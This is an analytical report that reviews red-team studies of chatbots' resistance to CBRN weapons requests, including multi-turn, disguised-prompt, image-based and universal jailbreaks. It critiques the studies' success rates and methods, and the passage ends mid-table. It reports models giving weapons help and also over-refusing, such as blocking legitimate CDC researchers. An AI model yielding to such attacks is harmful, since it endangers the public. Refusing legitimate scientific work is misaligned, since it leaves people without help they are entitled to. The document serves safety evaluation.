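The rankings changed considerably between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate but the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar single-turn rates, but GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5. Nova Micro, which had the highest single-turn rate, came fourth in the multi-turn test.

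All three Amazon models did better against the multi-turn attacks than the single-turn ones, so longer conversations do not always make a model easier to break. Conley and Chang do not explain why. The two tests may have asked about different things, since their prompts are sorted into different categories and are not presented as the same questions asked in two ways. Part of each difference may therefore come from the questions rather than the number of turns. The study is good evidence that a single-turn score can't stand in for a multi-turn score, but weaker evidence of how much an extra turn helps an attacker.

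Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, a fall of 44.83 percentage points. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the model and the test stayed the same. A buyer could learn very little from a result for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that did not give the reasoning setting.

The 15 multi-turn rates have a median of 16.2% but an average of 27.5%, because two models with very high rates pull the average up. Conley and Chang report weighted rates for groups such as categories of harm, where the rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. Each category they plot has only 75 attacks, or five per model, and they advise against drawing conclusions about a single model's results in one category.

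The study also compared five broad styles of multi-turn attack. The success rate depended much more on the model than on the style. Across all the models together, the styles had similar success rates, between about 20% and 30%, but within each style the rates for the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

The 6,986 attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, an average of nearly five each. Attacks within a conversation share the same history, so they are not independent, but the published margins of error were calculated with the bell-curve formula as if they were. If the attacks were spread evenly across the models, each model faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. By the same formula, the margin for Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% would be about 2.4 points if each attack counted as a separate observation and 5.4 points if each conversation did. Eight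 of the models had multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, and the results are too imprecise to rank most of them reliably. The differences between those eight and the two models above 70% are far too large to be due to chance.

The study covers many kinds of harm besides CBRN, including hate speech, profanity and violence, so GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% does not mean that it would answer a quarter of requests about biological weapons. Cisco tested those requests separately in a study reported in July 2026. In the broader study, Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that were likely to succeed, so the rates show how the models handled a difficult set of prompts, not how often they fail in ordinary use.

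Conley and Chang tested base models rather than finished products, which usually add a system prompt and filters. In *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is reasonable, but the reduction could be large for CBRN requests, because some developers have built classifiers specifically to block them. Conley and Chang also took their verdicts from an existing dataset without rechecking them. They don't report how many came from people and how many from software, so readers cannot correct the rates for grading errors.

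Cisco reports that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates tended to be wider for developers that publicly emphasise capability than for those that emphasise safety. This is probably one of the study's weakest findings, since it rests on five companies and someone's judgement of what each emphasises, though Cybersecurity Dive called it one of the most significant. Cisco sells software that protects AI models and says in its announcement that the findings inform that product.

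Conley and Chang suggest manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which would apply to eight of the 15 models. The rule helps identify models for which one test alone would give a misleading result, but it's a poor test of safety. It flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate, and would pass a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests.

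### The figures to publish with an ASR

Readers need five more pieces of information to interpret an ASR. The first column of the table lists them, and the second continues the example of four successes in 200 prompts.

| What to report | In the example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 different prompts, one try each, 50 per domain | Check the division and see whether repeated tries raised the rate |
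| Turns | One message and one reply | Avoid comparing the result with a test that used long conversations |
| Interval | 0.8% to 5.0% | See how far chance could have moved the result |
| Grader | An expert read every reply | Judge how many of the successes are real |
| Over-refusal rate | 12 of 200 matched harmless prompts, or 6% | See whether the product is safe only because it refuses so much |

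For attempts, Nguyen and colleagues also ask testers to record failed requests and the rule for stopping. Testers who stop at the first success on each question should say so, because they will have made fewer attempts than they were allowed.

Franco's results show why the over-refusal rate belongs on the list. The method that revised its requests succeeded in 5.02% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.52% against Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 returned an empty response much more often. Counting only the attempts that drew a reply, the rates were 9.74% and 10.13%, so most of Fable 5's advantage came from replying less. Empty responses still protect the public, since they contain no dangerous information, but only tests with harmless prompts could show whether Fable 5 returns them as often to legitimate users.

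## Results of tests made through public access

Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it, and several security firms have published their results. Enkrypt AI's are the most detailed for CBRN weapons. In the second quarter of 2025, the company tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral through APIs and reported the results in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*.

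### Enkrypt AI's ten models

Each model received 380 harmful prompts, 180 from FORTRESS and 200 of Enkrypt's own. Enkrypt's set had 50 prompts for each domain, divided equally among requests for facts, instructions, new ideas and guidance on synthesis. Enkrypt assumed an attacker who is motivated and good with technology but is not a weapons expert, and who can reword a request but has no special equipment.

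The company sent every prompt in three versions: a direct request, a disguised request, and one using the strongest attack in the study. It set the models to vary their answers as little as possible and collected one reply to each version, so the results don't show what a user could gain by asking again. Two raters classed each reply as safe or unsafe, and arbitration settled their disagreements. The raters agreed well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.87.

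| Version of the prompt | Median ASR, Enkrypt's 200 prompts | Median ASR, 180 FORTRESS prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Disguised | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Strongest | 86.0% | 81.1% |

The FORTRESS column starts much higher because red teamers had already disguised those prompts when they wrote them, so even Enkrypt's "direct" versions were not plain requests. Disguising them again made a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance.

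Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe replies to 13% of prompts overall, and Mistral Small to 94%. Depending on the attack, the rate ranged from 2% to 28% for Claude Opus 4 and from 89% to 96% for Mistral Small. Most of the other models did much worse against the strongest attack than against direct requests. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 27% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 17% to 86%. Llama would have looked clearly safer than GPT-4.1 if only direct requests had been tested, but the strongest attack worked about equally well on both.

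Information about chemical weapons was the easiest to get, with a median success rate of 71.3%, followed by biological (65.7%), radiological (58.2%) and nuclear weapons (55.1%). This order is only weak evidence that developers guard nuclear information better than chemical information, because Enkrypt does not describe any attempt to make the prompts equally difficult across domains. The chemical prompts may have been milder. Enkrypt also collected only 150 replies from each model per domain to its own prompts, so the margin of error for a single model is about eight points either way, which is more than the gap between any two neighbouring domains.

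Enkrypt concludes that most safeguards react to the surface of a request and miss the intent behind it. The large rise between direct requests and the strongest attack fits that explanation, but the middle row of the table fits it less well. Enkrypt designed the disguised versions to get past keyword filters. If the safeguards were mostly keyword filters, those versions should have done most of the damage, yet they gained far less than the strongest attack did. (A disguise can also make a request harder for the model to understand, which would hide part of the effect.)

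Enkrypt also treats Claude Opus 4's low rate as proof that current technology can provide strong protection. This is probably true of refusals, but Enkrypt could not see whether the model's training or a filter had blocked a request, and it did not publish an over-refusal rate.

### Checking Enkrypt's figures

Enkrypt reports 11,400 replies, which is ten models times 380 prompts times three versions. It also reports results for the harmless partner of each FORTRESS prompt, but sending those partners to every model in three versions would have added 5,400 replies, for a total of 16,800. Either the count leaves out these replies, or Enkrypt tested the harmless prompts in some way that it does not explain.

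It is also unclear what "attack success rate" means for the harmless prompts, since a good model should answer them. Enkrypt reports that the strongest attack doubled this rate. The raters may have flagged harmless answers as unsafe, or the attack may have turned harmless requests into harmful ones.

It is also unclear whether three of Enkrypt's figures, 33.8%, 51.5% and 86.0%, are medians or pooled success rates for all ten models. Enkrypt calls them medians in its detailed results and success rates in its abstract. Their mean is exactly 57.1%, the overall success rate Enkrypt reports. Pooled rates would be expected to match in this way, but medians would do so only by coincidence, unless Enkrypt calculated the overall rate by averaging them. The match also suggests that the overall rate covers only Enkrypt's own 200 prompts and leaves out FORTRESS.

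Enkrypt AI's web page about the study, *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, gives yet another set of results.

| Result | Paper | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 33.8% | 38.2% |
| Strongest attack | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 94% | 18.9% and 84.3% |
| Highest rate for direct requests | 89% | 83% |
| Requests to make a dangerous material more harmful | 92.9% overall | 92.9% at worst |

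The page gives no reason for the differences. It may describe an earlier version of the analysis. Both versions show the same broad pattern, but anyone who quotes a figure should name the version it came from. The last row is the study's most alarming result, but it calls for particular caution because these requests are not one of the four kinds of help Enkrypt used to categorize its prompts, and the paper does not give their number.

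The paper makes a more basic error in its reference list, where it credits FORTRESS to a 2024 conference paper with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among its authors. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues published FORTRESS in 2025. This does not change any measurement, but it suggests that nobody checked the paper very carefully.

Enkrypt counted three types of reply as unsafe: harmful help given freely, harmful help given with a warning, and replies that merely repeated harmful content from the prompt. The third type gives the user nothing new, but Enkrypt does not publish how many there were, so readers cannot exclude them from the 86.0%. Enkrypt also does not describe the raters' expertise or any check on whether the answers were correct. The 86.0% is therefore best read as the share of replies that complied with the request, and the share that would have helped someone is probably lower.

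Some of the requests were not about CBRN weapons. Enkrypt's selection from FORTRESS included prompts about explosives. The benchmark has at most 114 public prompts on the four CBRN domains, so at least 66 of the 180 requests were probably about explosives alone.

The ten models are also poorly matched. Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable model at the time, while Mistral Small is a small model, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how the two companies' best products compare. Enkrypt recorded the Mistral model as "mistral-small-latest", a label that always refers to the newest version.

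Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the study. BioTIER scores moved by more than ten points within weeks, so rates from the spring of 2025 are no basis for choosing a product at the end of 2026. Enkrypt's results are more useful as evidence about testing methods, because they show how much a score can depend on how the tester asks.

### Cisco's biological test and the 88% headline

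In July 2026 several news outlets reported that Cisco had got leading chatbots to give information about biological weapons. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* said in its headline that attack success rates "hit 88%", but that figure does not come from a test of biological weapons queries.

The article's higher figure matches the highest multi-turn rate, 88.30%, in the report that Conley and Chang published in May, which covered all kinds of harm. Its lower figure, 8%, matches the lowest rate in that report, 7.89%. The article and the report both describe a test of 15 models from the same five companies. The model with the 88.30% rate was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning switched off, but the press did not name Grok among the products in the biological test.

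A Wall Street Journal investigation made the biological test public. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July. According to The Next Web, Cisco's researchers used multi-turn conversations to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

Neither account gives the versions tested, the number of conversations, or the number that failed. It is also unclear whether the researchers used the public apps or the APIs. The test shows that all three could fail, but not how often. Five turns could be typical, or the quickest success out of hundreds of attempts.

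The reports do not name anyone who judged the answers Cisco obtained. Experts in biology and terrorism judged other answers in the same investigation, which came from real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Hundreds of people had asked it about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. The Next Web quotes the experts as calling some of the replies "dangerously accurate", while CybersecAsia has "deadly accurate", so at least one may be a paraphrase. OpenAI banned the users' accounts.

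| What readers saw | Where it came from | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| "Attack success rates hit 88%" | Cisco's report of May 2026 | One of 15 models, all kinds of harm |
| Safeguards bypassed within five turns | Cisco's biological test | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, biological weapons |
| "Dangerously accurate" answers | Experts' review of users' conversations | ChatGPT, poisons and biological weapons |

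No experts found 88% of the answers about biological weapons to be dangerously accurate, though a reader who combines the three rows could conclude that they did.

The users' conversations are arguably more worrying than Cisco's test, because the users were not professional testers and experts confirmed that some of the answers were accurate. But the conversations don't provide a failure rate, which would require a fair sample of the replies and the number of similar requests that ChatGPT refused. The experts saw only some of the conversations, and whoever selected them may have picked the worst.

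Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. This is plausible, but a buyer also needs to know how persistent the user must be and whether the developer would notice. The Next Web also reports that Claude's restrictions were too strict during a hantavirus outbreak, when they blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens.

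### Mindgard and the Kimi models

*Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026), a BBC article published on 29 September, reported that another security firm, Mindgard, had jailbroken two Moonshot AI models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mindgard said it had discovered the weakness in July. Its researchers persuaded the models to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations.

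Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC, "Once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic". If that is right, Mindgard had something close to a universal jailbreak. But he was describing a demonstration, so his claim can't be compared with Enkrypt's percentages. A model that talks freely about a subject can also give incorrect information about it.

Moonshot began an internal review and said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It told the BBC that it welcomed outside input "as a key pillar for building better and safer AI".

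Kimi K2.6 refused almost every prompt in RefusalBench, even the harmless ones. Mindgard, unlike Weidener and colleagues, was trying to break the model. A model that refuses even harmless requests from ordinary scientists can therefore still comply with someone who knows how to attack it.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, showed the same contrast more clearly. When Moonshot introduced the model in October, it said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published two weeks later by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under attack, in tests covering chemical, biological and cyber threats. The 99.4% is the highest rate reported, not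 an average.

These failures are harder to repair in an open-weight model such as K3.1 Pro. Moonshot can add filters and ban accounts on its own service, but it cannot do either for a copy that someone else runs. K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, so few people could run it on their own hardware, although other companies can host it. Reducing the model's abilities, as Moonshot did with hacking, also protects downloaded copies, but doing the same for biology would hinder legitimate research too.

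Other developers' open-weight models have also been vulnerable to persistent attackers. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* describes an earlier study by Chang and Conley in which such attacks succeeded between 25.86% of the time, against Google's model, and 92.78%, against Mistral's. These rates were two to ten times those for single prompts. The study was not specific to CBRN weapons, so it supports the general pattern but does not give a rate for dangerous biology or chemistry.

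### What the firms stand to gain

Cisco and Enkrypt sell products that protect AI models, and Mindgard is paid to test the models' security, so all three benefit when customers worry. Enkrypt advertises its report on a web page that lists "Shocking Discoveries" and describes one of them as a "catastrophe".

Enkrypt's commercial motive to report weaknesses does not make its results false. Developers have a motive to play down weaknesses in their products, and outside firms have found real ones. Enkrypt shared its findings with the affected developers before publication, giving them a chance to object or fix the problem. But it withheld its full set of prompts and the code for disguising them, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

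The motive is more likely to affect choices that look technical. A firm can choose prompts that it expects to succeed, as Cisco's team partly did in its May report. It can also count useless replies as successes, such as Enkrypt's repetitions, or promote its highest figure. These choices may be defensible, but they raise the figure that appears in headlines.

Selective publication is harder to detect. A security firm that fails to break a product has little to advertise and may never mention the attempt. Published tests could therefore make products look weaker than they are, even if each test is accurate. Enkrypt and Cisco partly avoid this problem by reporting results for every model in a comparison, including those that did well. With a single demonstration such as Mindgard's, a buyer would need to ask the firm which other models it tried and how many attempts failed.

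A sales motive is a poor explanation for the gap Enkrypt found between direct requests and attacks, because FAR.AI found an even larger one. FAR.AI is a non-profit and has no protective filter to sell to Moonshot's customers, though it is not entirely disinterested, since it does paid work for the European Union on CBRN risks.

### Where the tests agree and where evidence is thin

The clearest shared finding of the public tests is that a model's refusal of direct requests poorly predicts its resistance to attacks. Enkrypt found this in models from several companies, and FAR.AI found it in a much newer model.

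Models also differ greatly in how well they resist. Anthropic's models did comparatively well in both large comparisons. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate in Enkrypt's comparison, and Conley and Chang measured multi-turn rates of 11% to 16% for the five Claude models they tested. However, Cisco's researchers still got information about biological weapons from Claude.

There is much less evidence on whether the extracted answers would help anyone. In October 2025 NBC News reported a test in which OpenAI models gave weapons instructions. According to the New York Post (2025), an outside expert found that the material on biological weapons came from different sources and would not work as a complete guide. The expert called carrying it out "a major challenge", but added that a patient adviser who answers every question is still more useful than none. Scoring such answers therefore requires judging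 both whether the correct steps form a complete guide and how useful the advice would be if they do not.

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes transcripts that the biologist Kevin Esvelt and other scientists collected from chatbots. These scientists can judge the answers better than a hired rater can. However, Esvelt often plays a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology. His questions are probably much better than a novice's and may get answers that a novice would not know how to ask for or use.

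An AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test its model. He said, "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", which suggests that a user may not always need to know what to ask. *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests* reports his account without naming the company. Because the company hired him, he may have used a version that was never released to the public. If a public product did the same with novices, that would be much stronger evidence of uplift than a high success rate on a list of prepared questions.

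The tests also cover the four domains very unevenly. Cisco's test, Mindgard's reported findings and the scientists' transcripts mainly concern biology, and FAR.AI adds chemistry. Only Enkrypt's test covers radiological and nuclear weapons, with 50 prompts on each. Enkrypt doesn't describe any check of the nuclear answers by someone qualified to judge whether they were correct.

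## Testing with images

Most of the tests described so far used written prompts. Many models also accept photographs, screenshots and diagrams, and a model that refuses a written request may answer it when part of it is in an image. Developers have based much of their safety training on text, and a filter that checks only the typed message cannot detect what an image contains.

*EviSafe* (2026) points out that a written question can become risky when an image supplies a harmful object or phrase. For example, "How do I mix these?" is an ordinary question with a photo of flour and eggs, but a dangerous one with a photo of certain cleaning products. The text and the image may each look harmless alone, so a safeguard has to consider them together.

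Models that refuse harmful written requests may still comply when the requests use images or sound. In *Beyond Text*, an Enkrypt study, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1,900 prompts covering general harms, CBRN weapons and child sexual exploitation. In the worst cases, models that refused almost every written request gave prohibited help more than 75% of the time when similar content arrived as images or altered speech. For CBRN requests made with images, the highest attack success rate was 89% against Meta's Llama 4 models but only 17–24% against GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V. A single AI judge graded the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from almost zero to 75%.

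### Separating the effect of the picture

A tester has to send the same requests with and without an image to measure the image's effect. *MUSE* (2026) presents software for a related comparison. The software switches between text, images, audio and video during a conversation while keeping the attacker's goal the same.

A model may give a harmless reply only because it misread the image, so testers also need to know whether it understood the picture. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) therefore separates failures of image recognition from safe behaviour.

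Suppose a tester sends 100 dangerous requests with images. The model misreads 40 of the images and gives useless replies. It refuses 54 of the other 60 requests and answers six. The attack success rate is 6% overall, but 10% for the requests whose images the model understood. If the next version reads every image correctly and otherwise behaves the same way, its overall rate will rise to 10% even though nobody has weakened a safeguard. The tester should report both figures, because the first describes the current model and the second is a better guide to the next version.

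Counting refusals can hide this problem. Across eleven test runs, *EviSafe* found that models often gave a safe final reply without properly using the evidence in the image.

### Enkrypt's test of two Pixtral models

Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (May 2025) describes an image test of Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two models from the French company Mistral that accept text and images and reply in text. The test used 200 CBRN prompts and 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation, each converted into a text-image pair. Enkrypt accessed Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. People helped review the replies, but Enkrypt does not describe their expertise.

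Enkrypt's main figure was that 68% of the prompts produced harmful content. That figure mostly reflects child exploitation, the subject of 500 of the 700 prompts. The rate for CBRN prompts alone was 90%, so the overall figure understates the failure rate for weapons by 22 percentage points. If the 68% gives every prompt equal weight, the rate for child exploitation was about 59%.

It is unclear exactly what the 90% covers. Enkrypt says in one place that the CBRN test covers chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science, and in another that it covers chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. It also sensibly withheld most of the text of its sample answers, so outsiders cannot judge whether the answers were accurate.

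The test is also weak evidence about images. In a 2025 press release, Enkrypt AI attributes the failures to instructions hidden in image files rather than the typed text. To support that, Enkrypt would need to show that the models refused the same requests when they were typed, but its report doesn't make this comparison. Mistral Small did about as badly in Enkrypt's text study, so the Pixtral models might have reached 90% without images, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

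*Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (Davies, 2025) quotes a Mistral spokesperson, who responded that the company had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report in detail. The quoted statement does not mention CBRN weapons. The spokesperson also said that Mistral was working on red teaming with Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual abuse. Thorn told Euronews that it was not currently doing red teaming with Mistral, but that the two were in discussions.

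These results are for two models from more than 18 months ago, so they don't show how Mistral's current products would perform.

### What "40 times more likely" means

Enkrypt said in a press release that the Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information than comparable models, naming OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the comparison model's rate. A model that produces dangerous information 40 times as often as a rival would do so 20% of the time if the rival's rate were 0.5%, and 80% of the time if it were 2%.

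| Rival's rate | 18 times the rival's rate | 40 times the rival's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 20% |
| 2% | 36% | 80% |
| 2.25% | 40.5% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | Impossible (200%) |

The text of Enkrypt's report gives the ratios but not the rivals' rates, which a reader can estimate from Pixtral's 90%. A ratio of 18 implies that the rivals failed 5% of the time, and a ratio of 40 implies 2.25%. On 200 prompts, those rates would be ten unsafe replies and four or five. The difference between "18 times" and "40 times" could therefore be five or six replies.

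Chance alone could produce a difference that large. If a rival model gave five unsafe replies to 200 prompts, its rate would be 2.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 5.7%. Pixtral's rate would be 36 times as high, but even if its 90% rate were exactly right, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 84. If the rival gave no unsafe replies, the ratio would be undefined.

The difference in percentage points varies much less than the ratio. Pixtral's rate of 90% was 85 points higher than a rival's rate of 5%, and about 88 points higher than a rate of 2.25%. Either way, the Pixtral models did far worse on these prompts, but "90% compared with 2–5%" would have been more informative than "18 to 40 times".

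Enkrypt gives a ratio of 18 when comparing Pixtral Large with the two rival models, and 40 when comparing both Pixtral models with what appear to be the same rivals, but does not explain why it has two ratios. One caption names the older Claude 3 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may be a mistake. To interpret a ratio like this, readers need both rates and the number of prompts behind them.

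### SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test also uses images, but it tests knowledge rather than whether a picture can get past a safeguard. Some of its 322 questions include an image because practical laboratory work often depends on interpreting what one sees. This ability matters for uplift because a novice who cannot describe a failed experiment may still be able to photograph it.

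OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the format. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question presents a laboratory problem followed by four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at each statement would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

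The 36 experts who took the test scored an average of 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. Their low average therefore reflects a difficult test and strict marking more than a lack of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% in OpenAI's own testing.

OpenAI also gives Astra a second score, 63.11%, which counts refusals as correct answers. Astra declines some questions about research that could be misused, and the ordinary score gives it no credit for them even if it knew the answers. The second score assumes that it knew them all. The two scores differ by 7.33 percentage points, or about 24 of the 322 questions.

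| How the score treats refusals | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 55.78% |
| Left out of the calculation | 60.2% |
| As correct answers | 63.11% |

The middle figure is calculated from the other two. SecureBio leaves refusals out in its own tests but gave Astra 57.8%. It tested a pre-release version under its own conditions, so the figures need not match.

Astra would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong, so 63.11% is an upper limit. OpenAI uses it because underestimating a dangerous ability would be worse than overestimating it. The adjustment does not affect the conclusion here, since both scores are far above OpenAI's warning threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

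The adjustment matters much more on another of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 questions about hands-on knowledge. Astra scored 63.33% without the adjustment and 90.00% with it, and the threshold was 80%. Whether Astra passed therefore depended on how OpenAI treated about 16 refusals.

Evaluators can test a helpful-only version of the model to measure this rather than assume it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of both a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the version OpenAI planned to release.

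The refusals raise Astra's score of 63.11%, whereas in a safeguard test they would lower the attack success rate. Readers could easily mistake the score for the share of dangerous requests that Astra answers.

Many of the questions are text-only, so the overall score does not measure how well a model reads images. SecureBio also publishes scores for the text-only questions, and comparing the two can help show whether images lower a model's score. The comparison is approximate because the questions with images may be harder for other reasons.

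### What developers publish about images

OpenAI introduced its safeguard test for images in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025). The test combines text and images in requests that the model should not fulfil and measures how often the reply is safe. Its six categories were hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. ChatGPT agent replied safely 97.9% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the category.

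None of the six categories specifically covers CBRN weapons. Some requests about weapons may fall under attack planning or illicit activity, but readers cannot separate them from the rest.

OpenAI has continued to use its image tests, including for GPT-5.5 Instant. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it ran the tests it had introduced with ChatGPT agent and reported that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did slightly worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about as well as their predecessors but improved significantly on erotic content.

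OpenAI reports how well Astra answers biology questions that include images, and how safely it handles other harmful requests that include images. It also reports how often Astra refuses dangerous biology requests, but does not give a separate rate for those that include images, which a buyer would need to judge whether Astra's biological safeguards cover images.

Amazon has come closer to testing this for chemistry. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) used pictures of the structures of 105 chemicals, which specialists had classed as dangerous, safe or contested. Some of the pictures were deliberately imperfect. The specialists wrote questions about each chemical, with accurate answers for the safe questions and rules for when the model should refuse the dangerous ones. To do well, a model has to recognise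 the chemical, judge the danger and either answer correctly or refuse.

Nova 2.0 Lite's accuracy was between that of two earlier Amazon models, Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova Premier, and it handled dangerous questions more safely than Nova Premier. The safe questions keep a model from scoring well by refusing everything. But a single accuracy score does not show whether a model misread a structure, refused a safe question or answered a dangerous one, and the last matters far more to the public.

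Krishna and colleagues also report Nova 2.0 Lite's best result from three reasoning settings. This is a cautious choice for a test of dangerous knowledge, because it shows the most the model can do. But in a test of refusals, it can make the model look safer than it is, because an attacker could choose the setting with the weakest safeguards. The chemical picture test measures both, so readers need the results for each setting.

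### How few independent tests there are

No third-party evaluator appears to have published a CBRN success rate for attacks using images, audio or video in 2026. SecureBio's virology test is independent and includes images, but it measures knowledge rather than attack success. Amazon's chemical test covers refusals, but Amazon ran it on its own model. The closest match is an October 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues. It tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

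Independent researchers tested models with images in 2026, but their published results mainly concern harm in general. *MUSE* covers 11,700 test runs on six models, and *EviSafe* draws on 9,399 records from public safety datasets. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluates seven models, including some that generate images. The project's web page reports that GPT-5.2 scored highest on the tests that combine text and images, with safe replies 92.14% of the time.

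That average is weak evidence about any particular kind of harm. The researchers report that models scored as low as 44% on memes whose harmful meaning depended on cultural knowledge. A model's safeguards for CBRN images could be much better or worse than its average, and only a test of those images would show which.

There is even less evidence about audio and video. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary spoken requests with unaltered audio succeeded up to 25% of the time on technical subjects, but they did not test video. A company whose product accepts speech or video therefore has almost no public CBRN results to use, and a good score on written prompts is not a substitute for them.

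## Measuring the effort needed to defeat safeguards

When a product refuses almost everything, its attack success rate becomes hard to interpret. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, red teamers on a platform run by the security firm Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of 0.98%, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. Those reports came down to only six distinct jailbreaks. More hopeless attempts would have lowered the rate, but there would still have been six ways past the model's refusals. (OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were grading mistakes.)

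For well-defended products, testers therefore often report how long skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak.

### Why a reusable method matters most

OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects an attacker to need a model's help for weeks or months. It came to that view in 2025 after mapping the stages of a biological attack with outside specialists. An attacker who needs help for that long needs a way around the model's safeguards that keeps working.

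Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers from a product that answers 2% of such requests, and that each try is independent. Each answer would take 50 tries on average, so the attacker would send about 2,500 requests and get about 2,450 refusals, any of which could draw attention to the account. With a reliable universal jailbreak, the attacker would need only about 50 requests. Most of the effort would go into finding the jailbreak, and testers try to measure that effort.

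The time needed to find a jailbreak matters more if the developer fixes jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could train a new classifier on a reported jailbreak in 30–40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. In one trial, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The training also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

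Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is reassuring only if attackers need repeated access over several days. Someone who could collect all 50 answers in one day would lose little if the developer fixed the vulnerability the next day.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The best-known figures on effort come from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks in every system, and that these reliably extracted prohibited information nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

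AISI also compared two unnamed models released six months apart. With the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked on 98% of harmful requests. The second took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which worked on 89%. The widely quoted 40-fold increase in effort is the approximate ratio of these two times.

In both tests, an expert tried to find a universal attack with a high success rate on biological misuse requests. AISI does not say whether the same person ran both tests, or whether access to the two systems was equal. The second test also required inventing an attack, which is much harder than looking up a known weakness, as the expert did in the first. If nobody had published that weakness, the first test might have taken hours too.

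A single pair of times is also a very small sample. If, as a rough model, every hour of searching has the same chance of success, then one search that took seven hours is compatible with a true average of about two hours to more than 270, using a 95% interval. The ratio between the two models' averages could be anywhere from about 1 to more than 1,500. The pair shows that one leading system was much harder to break than an earlier one, at least for this team, but not that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger in six months.

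The rest of AISI's evidence argues against such a general trend, because the time needed varied greatly even among recent systems.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
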